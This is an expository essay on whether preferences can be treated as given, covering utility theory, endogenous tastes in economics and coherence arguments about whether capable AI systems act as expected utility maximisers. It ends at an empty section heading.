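# Can preferences be treated as given? The exogeneity assumption in models of AI as a utility maximiser

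## Utility functions and the assumption that preferences are given

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers more. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and what risks they will take. AI safety researchers use them to reason about how very capable AI systems would behave and what people should want such systems to pursue. The usual model derives an agent's choice from its preferences, its beliefs and the options open to it, without explaining where the preferences came from.

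Economists call preferences exogenous when a model takes them as inputs and nothing in the model can change them. This assumption does little harm in a study of bread prices. But when engineers try to give a machine preferences, or build one to serve people's preferences, it matters more how preferences arise and whether they exist at all apart from the mechanism that acts on them.

### From a ranking to numbers

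A preference relation compares options two at a time, and the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines both cases in terms of weak preference, which means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If the agent also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent. Otherwise, it strictly prefers B.

Such comparisons form an ordering if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other, so the ranking has no gaps. An agent that finds two options equally good is indifferent between them, which still counts as ranking them. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that violates transitivity may prefer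 B to A, C to B and A to C, and a trader could then charge it a fee for each swap around this cycle.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, uses a simple example to show how complete and transitive preferences yield a utility function. Jill lists some foods on lined paper, with the foods she prefers in higher rows and ties in the same row. Because her preferences are complete, every food gets a row, and because they are transitive, no food lands in two. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is an ordinal utility function, and only the order of the numbers carries information.

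A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles, because averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

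John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s, in the book that founded game theory. They took preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, and imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
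- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when it finds "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", whatever N is and for any p above zero.

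The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ),

where the p's are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes x₁ to xₙ and the q's are those that M gives them. Such an agent is an expected utility maximiser. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so au + b, with a positive, serves as well as u. Hausman likens it to temperature, which one can measure in centigrade or Fahrenheit.

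Each of the axioms can be disputed as a requirement of rationality. Suppose Arlo prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow death by torture. Continuity implies that some gamble between the $100 and the torture is worth at least $10 to him, and Hausman asks whether he would be irrational to turn it down. Independence has drawn most of the controversy, though at first it looks easier to defend. If two coin-flip gambles pay the same on tails and one pays better on heads, it is hard to see a reason to choose the other.

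The encyclopedia's worked example has three holidays. A holidaymaker prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Offer her Bangkok for certain against a ticket that pays Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until she no longer cares which she gets. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Then

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

We can now use Bangkok's utility of 3/4 to predict choices she has not yet faced. Suppose one ticket gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and another gives a 2/5 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are 3/8 and 2/5, so she prefers the second. The axioms imply the same preference without using utilities. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so independence allows that chance to replace Bangkok in the first ticket. The first ticket is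 then equivalent to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which is less than the 2/5 chance the second gives. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok would have a utility of 4 and the tickets would have expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, so she would still prefer the second.

### What the theorem leaves open

In that example, the preferences came first and the function came last. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* contrasts this standard order with a naive version of decision theory, which takes probabilities and utilities as primitive and derives advice from them. Hausman warns against an easy slip into the naive version, such as imagining that the holidaymaker picks the second ticket because it contains more utility. Jill takes a banana over an apple because she prefers it. Utility only marks the banana's place in her ranking and is not a further good she is after. Calling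 her a utility maximiser means that she ranks no available option above the one she chooses.

A utility function that fits an agent's preferences need not describe anything going on inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make this point about stronger theorems, which derive an agent's degrees of belief as well as its utilities from its preferences. They observe that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, although it is not one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg treat as dispositions to act, do not change, so he now wants Irene Adler in danger but still chooses what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the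 same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

One could object that no mind could be in that state, because some law of psychology ties desire to preference. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption that is not part of the theorem. Their reply seems right, and it also applies to machines. The fact that an AI's choices fit some utility function is not enough to establish whether the function is written down anywhere in the system, or whether changing a stored number would change what the system does.

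### Three meanings of "exogenous"

A variable is exogenous if its value is set outside the model and endogenous if the model determines it. Whether a variable is exogenous therefore depends on the model, not on the thing the variable describes. A textbook model of the money market takes national income as given and determines the interest rate, while a textbook model of the goods market takes the interest rate as given and determines income. In a model that combines the two, both variables are endogenous.

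Whether a preference is given depends on the scope of the model. In Hausman's example, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream until she reads in the newspaper that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli. In a model of ice-cream sales, her first preference is an input. In a wider model that includes her beliefs about food and her wish to stay healthy, her preference between flavours is derived from those beliefs and that wish. The wider model still takes a preference as given, but it is now her preference for health. Hausman finds a tension in how economists describe preferences as given, because if they had nothing to say about how preferences form, they could explain a choice only by saying that the person preferred it.

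"Preferences are exogenous" can therefore make at least three claims, and an argument may need one of them while its author has defended another.

The weakest version of the assumption is that treating preferences as fixed is convenient for the question at hand. Hausman reads most economists this way. On his account, the requirement separates the questions that interest them from other questions about decision-making, and it makes the theory usable. The model does not cover a person who changes her mind or stops to deliberate about what she wants, but she is not therefore irrational. Evidence that tastes change does not refute this version of the assumption, though it may be unhelpful for other reasons.

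The stronger claim of insulation is that preferences do not respond to the processes the model describes. If this is true, a higher price changes what a shopper buys but not how much she likes the product. The claim is empirical, and its truth depends on the process and the time span. It may be true of a week's shopping but false of twenty years of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists habit, imitation and parental influence among the forces that researchers have used to explain changes in preference. A model that includes one of those forces but still holds preferences fixed contains a mistake.

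The strongest version of the assumption is separateness, the claim that an agent's preferences are facts about the agent that hold independently of the mechanism that enacts them. The mechanism can do its job well or badly, and one could in principle replace it and keep the preferences. Separateness and insulation, the claim that preferences do not change with use or exposure, do not imply each other. A cash machine's "preference" for paying out the exact sum never shifts with use, yet it may be nothing more than the circuits that count the notes. A person's taste could be a real state of that person and still grow with exposure.

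### Mental states or patterns of choice

Whether the separateness claim makes sense depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economics could do without unobservable states of mind. This idea became revealed preference theory. If Mimi picks x when she could have had y, she has revealed that she likes x at least as well. Her choices are consistent if, having picked x with y available, she never picks only y from any set that contains both. When her choices are consistent in this sense, we can use them to construct a transitive ranking that yields the same choices. The ranking is also complete, because people always choose something.

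If preferences are a summary of the choices an agent makes, they cannot be separated from the mechanism that produces those choices. If the mechanism changes so that the agent chooses differently, its preferences have changed by definition. The agent also cannot choose against its preferences by mistake.

Hausman thinks this last consequence is reason to reject the theory. Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. Preferences therefore cannot be inferred from choices without assumptions about beliefs. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but a model of his decision to propose has to include which answer he wants. Defenders can reply that economists use "preference"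 as a technical term. Hausman answers that economists go on to explain share prices and strategic behaviour by what people believe and want, which the technical term leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent philosophers who still defend the theory, on the grounds that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box.

On the rival, mental reading, preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices. The separateness claim is at least intelligible on this reading, because a cause can be present without its usual effect. But some who take this view deny that machines have preferences and allow only that they behave as if they did. Functionalists take a middle position. They identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, in a person or a machine, and count it as real if the best theory of that behaviour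 needs it. The separateness claim is then true in a limited sense, since different mechanisms could realise the same preference, but the preference exists only if some mechanism plays that role.

### The argument for a correct utility function

One plan for making a powerful AI safe is to find out what people want, write it down as a utility function and build a machine that maximises it. The argument for the plan has four premises:

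1. There are human preferences to find.
2. A utility function can represent them.
3. Engineers can build an AI that maximises that function.
4. The AI will go on doing so.

The first premise relies on separateness. Revealed preference theory would make the premise easy to satisfy, since any consistent chooser has a revealed ranking. But that ranking would include the chooser's errors, and an AI that served it would have given Romeo the poison he wanted because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead. Treating preferences as mental states may give the AI a better target, but one that is harder to identify. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* describes a further possibility, which goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. For a given person, there may be some utility function on which her values would converge if she had the time and resources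 to reflect. That function would be a product of her reflection, and so endogenous to it. It would be a fact about the person alone only if every reasonable way of reflecting led her to the same function.

Even if people have preferences, those preferences may violate the axioms, in which case no utility function represents them exactly. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter suggests that this matters little, because no AI could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences and a consistent approximation is a reasonable compromise. Another replies that he loves his children and likes chocolate, but at any given moment he is far more likely to be fed up with the children than with the chocolate. He wants an AI to respect the greater preference over the steadier one, and he does not know how to write a general rule for that. His choices from moment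 to moment do not determine which approximation is correct, so someone has to judge the approximations by a standard that comes from elsewhere.

The common prediction that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised some utility function does not support the third premise. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes that prediction from hypotheses about human values, and separates a version about the first human-level systems from one about systems far beyond them. Both versions predict only that some utility function will fit the AI's behaviour, while the plan needs a particular one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not help the builders either, because it describes preferences an agent already has and contains no method for producing an agent with a specified list of preferences.

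As for the fourth premise, a system could remain a perfect maximiser while changing what it maximises. Living alongside the AI could also alter what people want, so a function that was correct on the first day may be wrong a year later, even if the machine has followed it exactly. The premise therefore requires the machine's function to be protected from change, and the plan requires the same of people's preferences if the function is to stay correct.

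## A listener who comes to like music: changing tastes in economics

Under the law of diminishing marginal utility, each further unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall held that the law applies to someone whose tastes stay the same. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, but Marshall did not consider this a real exception, because their tastes have time to change over a long period of listening. His explanation preserves the law but leaves the change in tastes outside the theory.

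Milton Friedman thought economists could take preferences as given. Jacobs (2016) quotes his defence in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists model unstable preferences. Friedman described a division of labour in which the economist traces the consequences of a given set of wants and the psychologist explains how people come to have them. This argument supports only the claim that fixed preferences are convenient for the question at hand, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the listener's tastes changed.

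Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected the division of labour. They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, the listener's taste for music stays the same while the amount she must give up to enjoy it changes.

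### Cheaper appreciation

In Stigler and Becker's model, people get no utility directly from the things they buy. They get it from "commodities" that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. An evening with a record is an input, and the commodity is music appreciation. The listener's utility function is

U = U(M, Z),

where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z stands for all other commodities. This function never changes. In year j she produces appreciation

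Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

from hours of listening, tⱼ, and a stock of musical skill, Sⱼ, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. More hours and more skill both yield more appreciation, and skill also makes each hour more productive. The stock of skill depends on her past:

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ),

where Eⱼ is the effect of education. If past appreciation adds to the stock, the addiction is beneficial. If past consumption runs the stock down, as with heroin, it is harmful.

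Nobody sells appreciation, but it has a shadow price, which is what one more unit costs her to produce. Stigler and Becker derive

πⱼ = w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ.

Here w is her hourly wage, which measures what an hour is worth to her, and MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that another hour would yield. Aⱼ is the value of the time she will save in later years because today's listening builds her skill. She divides her time so that the ratio of the marginal utilities of M and Z equals the ratio of their shadow prices. As her skill grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation tends to fall and she consumes more of it.

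In an invented example, the listener has ten free hours a week. An hour of music yields S units of appreciation, where S is her skill, so t hours yield M = S × t. An hour of anything else yields one unit of Z. Her utility in every year is √M + √Z. Her skill starts at 1, and next year it will be 1 plus a tenth of this year's weekly appreciation.

If she does not look ahead, she splits the first year's hours evenly and gets 5 units of appreciation from five hours of music. This listening raises her skill to 1.5, so a unit of appreciation now takes her two thirds of an hour instead of a full hour. Her best division becomes six hours of music and four of everything else, and her appreciation rises to 9. She has come to want more music after hearing it, but her utility function, √M + √Z, has not changed.

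Stigler and Becker's listener does look ahead. If she plans for both years and weights them equally, she listens for about 6.9 hours a week in the first year and 6.3 in the second, while her appreciation rises from 6.9 to 10.7. Some of the early listening is an investment, because a unit of appreciation takes her an hour in the first year but saves her time later worth about a third of an hour. Its shadow price is therefore roughly 0.66 hours. In the second year there is no later period to invest for, so A is zero and the price is 0.59 hours. A person can therefore become fonder of music, by any ordinary standard, while spending less time on it.

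Whether the hours rise or fall depends partly on elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. If the short-sighted listener has the utility function −1/M − 1/Z, her demand is much less elastic, and she cuts her listening from 5 hours to 4.5 while her appreciation rises from 5 to 6.7. The same function can describe heroin use if the ten hours become ten dollars, M becomes euphoria, and each unit of euphoria reduces the stock by a tenth instead of adding a tenth. The stock then falls from 1 to 0.5, and with constant tastes the user raises spending on heroin from $5 to nearly $5.90 while euphoria falls from 5 to 2.9.

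Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people would have said that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would barely reduce addicts' use and would mostly take their money, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good would reduce its use a good deal.

### Skill or taste

Stigler and Becker thought it impossible to prove directly that tastes are fixed. They defended the assumption because it makes economists keep looking for explanations. An economist who can attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste can stop there, without looking for a price or an income that changed. Becker had already made a sharper version of this argument with Robert Michael in 1973. As Jacobs reports it, they argued that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so a model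 that let preferences change could explain any observation by saying that they had changed, without showing why.

Jacobs thinks the charge applies equally to fixed tastes. Circumstances are never quite the same twice, so when a person chooses differently, a modeller can always find another difference to put into the utility function or, failing that, suppose that some unobserved factor changed. Jacobs's prime example of such a factor is the human capital in Stigler and Becker's model. Tyler Cowen wrote in 1989 that supposing that listening changes music's ability to produce relaxation does not look radically different from supposing that it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller is free to choose the amount of capital, the production functions and even what the commodities are. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable,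 and so is no improvement on saying that tastes change.

The invented listener's case shows how close the two descriptions are. Substituting M = S × t into her utility function gives √S × √t + √Z. If we call √S the strength of her taste for listening instead of referring to skill, her taste rises from 1 to about 1.22, and she goes from five hours a week to six, just as before. A diary of her listening would look the same under either description. More generally, according to Jacobs, Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model of habit in which past consumption enters the utility function directly and people foresee its effect.

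The predictions about hours and taxes come from a structure in which past consumption builds or destroys a stock, and the stock alters the value of present consumption. They hold whether the stock is called skill or taste, so they do not favour fixed tastes. Only evidence from outside the diary could help show which it is. If ear training raised people's demand for music they had never heard, or if people who came to want more music could also follow a fugue better, "skill" would name something measurable. Stigler and Becker do say that education helps to explain why educated people consume more good music, but they define good music, in a parenthesis, as music that educated people like.

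The choice of name matters more when someone has to judge whether the person is better off. Stigler and Becker infer that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences has higher utility than he would if he could not use it. Jacobs lists critics, including Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof, who describe addicts as caught between short-term and long-term interests and point to those who agree to enter a clinic. Becker replied in 1992 that an addict could have made the best choice given what he knew and still regret it, because he did not know how much each further dose would deepen the addiction. This explains regret, but it less easily explains why someone who knows what the next dose will do, and wants not to want it, still takes it.

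### Properties that come to matter

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, let preferences between options change, and derive each change from something that stays the same. Every option has properties, such as being sweet or being healthy. At any time only some of these properties motivate the agent, and the set of those that do is her motivational state. Call it K. Her preferences are property-based if there is a single ranking of bundles of properties such that, for every state K and all options x and y,

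she finds x at least as good as y in state K exactly when {the properties in K that x has} ranks at least as high as {the properties in K that y has}.

Dietrich and List call this ranking the weighing relation. In their example, an agent chooses between cakes, and her weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. If only sweetness motivates her, a sweet, unhealthy cake counts as {sweet} and a healthy, unsweetened one as the empty bundle, so she prefers the sweet cake. When health comes to motivate her too, she compares {sweet} with {healthy} and her preference reverses, even if she always knew which cake was healthy.

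The music listener fits the same pattern. Suppose she ranks interwoven voices above a catchy tune. A pop song has the tune and a fugue has the voices. While only the tune moves her, she prefers the song. After a year of concerts, the interwoven voices move her too, and she prefers the fugue. On this account, exposure has changed which properties she responds to, and she already ranked the two properties before she had noticed one of them.

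The model rules out some changes in preference. The agent who preferred sweet cakes to plain ones when only sweetness mattered to her must, once health matters too, still prefer a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, unhealthy one, because neither has the new property. Dietrich and List adopt the general axiom that if a further property becomes motivating and neither of two options has it, the preference between them does not change. A second axiom makes the agent indifferent between options that share all the properties that motivate her. They prove that, provided the overlap of any two possible states is itself a possible state, preferences are property-based exactly when both axioms hold.

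To predict what someone will choose, a modeller also needs a hypothesis about which observable situations produce which states. Dietrich and List acknowledge this and show that even a partial hypothesis has consequences. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort options into no more than eight grades (2³), however many options there are.

Dietrich and List argue that learning cannot account for all changes in preference, even if a defender of fixed preferences might say that the listener has simply learned something about fugues. New information usually rules possibilities out for good, whereas people switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would give in to the tempting properties of wine.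 He can predict this without expecting to learn anything about wine there.

They have largely moved what is taken as given up a level rather than explained where preferences come from, and they come close to granting this. They point out that one can reread the weighing relation as a stable, more fundamental preference over options as the agent perceives them, and they think that which reading is better depends on psychology. The model does not explain where the weighing relation came from, and it takes as a primitive which properties motivate a person at a given time. Still, it is much more constrained than a model that allows a new utility function for every change of mind, because one ranking has to generate a person's preferences in every state.

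### A taste assembled from memories

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, do without a utility function altogether. The group, most of it at Google DeepMind, models a person as if her brain contained a large language model, a network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text will go on. Her situation reaches her as a piece of text. She retrieves relevant memories and has the network answer three questions in turn: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The last answer is her action. In symbols,

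a ~ p(· | z),

which means that she draws her action a from the probabilities that the network p assigns to possible continuations of z, the text that holds her observation, her memories and her earlier answers. No term in this formula is a reward. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people literally put these questions to themselves, only that language is a good enough tool for modelling what they do.

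Their musical example compares sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music with electronic dance music. Someone who remembers happily listening to the folk music many times, and to dance music only a few, concludes that she is the kind of person who likes folk music. When she next has to choose, that description is part of the text, and the most likely continuation is that she puts on the folk music. This gives her another memory of listening to it. With enough repetition, the network itself learns the pattern, and she no longer needs the description to make the choice. Behaviour here causes the preference, which is the reverse of the usual order in economics.

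In a shorter version published in March 2026, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues use rock music as their example. They write that when a person thinks "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", she is inferring this from her experiences, under the influence of the groups she belongs to, rather than reporting on an existing utility function. They also object to methods that infer a fixed reward function from behaviour. If someone plays rock one year and electronic music the next, a fixed function over the two genres cannot fit both years. That is true, but Stigler and Becker's function includes a stock of skill and is not over genres, so it can stay fixed while the music a person plays changes.

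In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues accept that a reward theorist can repair the theory, for example by letting slow evolution set the preferences that fast learning then uses, and that such repairs work within limits. They object that the repairs complicate the theory, and they compare reward functions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles with which ancient astronomers kept their model of the planets in line with observation. They also argue that pattern completion can do whatever a reward theory can, because if the text includes "the goal is to maximise r", a powerful enough network will continue it with the action that maximises r. They conclude that their theory is simpler because one mechanism covers everything.

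This argument proves less than Leibo and colleagues want. If a theory can reproduce any behaviour that a utility function can, given suitable memories and a suitable network, then Sobel's complaint about free choices applies to it as well. It is also odd to count a network trained on a large part of human writing as a single assumption. Leibo and colleagues answer that reward theories need such a network too, to represent common sense. That may be true of a general theory of human conduct, but a model of one person's listening hours does not need one, since two variables and a square root explained a good deal.

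It is also doubtful that the actor starts without preferences. The 2024 paper defines a preference by the network's probabilities: given some text, the actor weakly prefers x to y if the network is at least as likely to choose x. By that definition, an actor whose network is already trained has preferences between rock and folk before she has heard either. The paper also assumes that the network chooses with "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". In 2026 Leibo and colleagues say that they need not assume even an initial ranking. It is true that no modeller has to write one down, but the network acquires one in training. The theory therefore takes as given the culture that the trained network has absorbed.

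Biology may also supply part of what is given in preferences. Hunters may watch a herd follow its rules for years without adopting any of them, so exposure alone cannot form a taste or a norm. Something has to determine which exposures count, and part of it is presumably inborn. The folk-music example relies on memories of *happily* listening, but the theory does not explain why the first hearings were happy. Leibo and colleagues allow for influences that do not come from society, such as the pain of a burn. In 2026 they add that they start from a culturally competent adult to stay neutral on nature and nurture. That is reasonable, but it means their account of how tastes form begins after tastes have partly formed. A mixed view seems more likely than either extreme, with inborn dispositions governing how experience shapes tastes and experience supplying much of what people end up liking.

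### Markets that change what people want

The economist Samuel Bowles extended the question from a single listener to whole economies. His 1998 survey, *Endogenous Preferences*, concerns the effect of markets and other economic institutions on the values and tastes of the people who live with them. Economists usually compare two ways of organising a market by asking which one better satisfies people's preferences. If the two also produce different preferences, the comparison has no fixed standard.

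Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's well-known comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. Titmuss suggested that payment can drive out the charitable motive. In Dietrich and List's terms, a donor who attends to the money may no longer be motivated at all by the benefit to others. The payment, which was supposed to work through her existing preferences, would then have changed them.

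The effect can also reinforce itself. Jacobs describes a 1990 model by Hahnel and Albert in which people adapt their preferences to prices. An efficient equilibrium still exists if everyone fully understands how their preferences form, but it is unstable. If something distorts a price, people's tastes shift towards the distorted price and make the distortion worse, which could not happen in a model with insulated preferences.

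Stigler and Becker explain the effect of advertising without assuming that tastes change. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that consumers want a commodity such as prestige, and that advertising makes them believe, rightly or wrongly, that a piece of jewellery yields more of it. If a buyer thinks she gets g units of prestige from a piece with a shop price of p, each unit costs her p/g. Advertising raises g, so prestige becomes cheaper and she buys more jewellery, though her taste for prestige is unchanged. This is the same argument they made about music, except that here the stock may consist of false beliefs.

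### When a larger utility function explains anything

All these replies enlarge the utility function. When a preference has changed, the modeller adds a variable and recovers a fixed preference over a wider set of things. Often there is nothing wrong with that. Jacobs remarks that nobody would be surprised if a shopper switched from buying winter boots in January to buying ice cream in July at constant prices. Adding temperature to her utility function explains the change, because temperature can be measured without reference to what she buys. The same function also predicts what she will do in a cold July, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

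Musical skill passes this test if someone can measure it, or can at least commit to a rule for its growth before seeing the diary. If the only evidence that her skill grew is that she listens more, the enlarged function redescribes the change without explaining it, just as some utility function can be made to fit any behaviour. Similarly, motivating properties need an observable situation that activates them, and false beliefs about jewellery need some sign of the belief other than the purchase. Leibo and colleagues face the same problem if they may choose the memories after the fact, but they can avoid it by writing the memories down first, then running the simulation to see what the actor picks.

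Two descriptions of the listener that predict the same choices can still lead to different advice. Suppose a machine instructed to maximise her utility could raise her S from 1 to 1.5 overnight, without effort from her. She would then move from five hours of music a week to six. If S is skill, her utility rises from √5 + √5, about 4.47, to √9 + √4, which is 5, and the machine should go ahead. If √S is the strength of her taste, raising S changes what she wants. By the utility function she had the day before, √t + √Z, her new week gives her a utility of √6 + √4, about 4.45, which is slightly less than her old week gave her. Her choices fit both descriptions equally well, so a machine that had learned her utility function from her choices alone would have no basis for deciding whether to raise S.

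## A traveller with circular preferences: what "sufficiently optimised" assumes

The plan to give an AI a correct utility function assumes that the AI will maximise one. Many writers on AI safety expect any sufficiently capable system to do so, whatever its builders intended, because of coherence arguments. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs match those of some expected utility maximiser. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an incoherent agent will lose something it values and gain nothing in return. If these arguments work, whatever makes an AI better at getting what it wants should also make it more coherent.

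The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought the argument into AI safety. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the web version of a conference talk, was that an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation. He defined exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values", and called a circular preference the simplest such weakness. The accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), adds that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, which goes well beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

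In his version, the 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky makes no claim about how the agent represents its goals. Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many articles on AI safety.

### Three taxi rides

The traveller in Yudkowsky's example prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. She will pay $50 for a taxi to a city she prefers to the one she is in. Suppose she starts in Berkeley with $1,000. The ride to San Francisco leaves her with $950, the ride to San Jose with $900, and the ride back to Berkeley with $850. She is $150 poorer, in the same city, and may be ready to repeat the trip. Her three rides are a dominated strategy, which means that another available option, staying in Berkeley, is better by her own preferences.

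It matters which of her preferences we use to judge this. If she had a utility function over combinations of place and money, the three rides would imply

u(Berkeley, $1,000) < u(San Francisco, $950) < u(San Jose, $900) < u(Berkeley, $850).

These inequalities are consistent, since they would fit a traveller who wanted to be rid of her money. Her choices of ride are contradictory only if she would also rather be in Berkeley with $1,000 than in Berkeley with $850. Yudkowsky adds this as a proviso, assuming that she has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy, alongside her incoherent preference for places. He therefore measures her loss by a part of her preferences that is already coherent.

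Most people would accept the proviso, but it determines which of her preferences she has to give up. The traveller considered each of her three exchanges an improvement, yet she dislikes the result. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that she could infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. One reason not to infer this is that money buys other things. If she stopped minding the loss of $150, she would also have to stop minding the loss of whatever else it could have bought her, whereas she could give up one preference between cities and leave the rest of her life much as it was. This is a good reason to keep the preference for money, but only for someone who has many other preferences, most of them consistent.

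Yudkowsky's other example, a simplified form of the Allais paradox, doesn't involve circular preferences. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $5 million is 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9. The second requires a tenth of that utility to be below 0.09, which means the utility of $1 million must be below 0.9. Anyone with both preferences violates the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a tenth.

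To show how this violation can lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the 10% chance of $1 million. The player pays a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. A ten-sided die then gives her a one-in-ten chance of staying in the game. If she stays in, she is choosing between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Nine times in ten she ends up a penny poorer than if she had never touched the switch, and otherwise two pennies poorer.

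If she foresees the second offer, she can keep both pennies by leaving the switch alone, without changing her preferences between the gambles. The traveller could likewise adopt a rule never to pay to return to a city she has paid to leave. Starting in Berkeley with $1,000, she would then stop in San Jose with $900. She would no longer go in circles, but she would still rather be in Berkeley with her original $1,000. An agent can therefore avoid an obvious loss and still have incoherent preferences.

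Some incoherent agents do not face a certain loss at all. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the case for expecting coherent AI into three claims:

- Violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- An AI as capable as a human will not be exposed in this way.
- Knowing that an AI acts like an expected utility maximiser helps people predict what it will do.

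Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects all three. Against the claim about guaranteed losses, he points out that nobody has found such a series of trades for an agent that violates continuity. Suppose Arlo would rather take $10 than any gamble between $100 and death by torture, however good the odds. If he also prefers $99.99 to $10, he will give up a penny of the $100 to avoid a risk of torture, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. Arlo pays the same penny however small the risk, but he does get a benefit in return.

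An AI that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would make the same kind of payment, and Bales sees no clear reason why further optimisation would stop it. He suggests that modellers could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and accept a looser model that may predict less. He suspects that the argument from guaranteed losses does work for completeness. Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems*.

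### How optimisation is supposed to remove the losses

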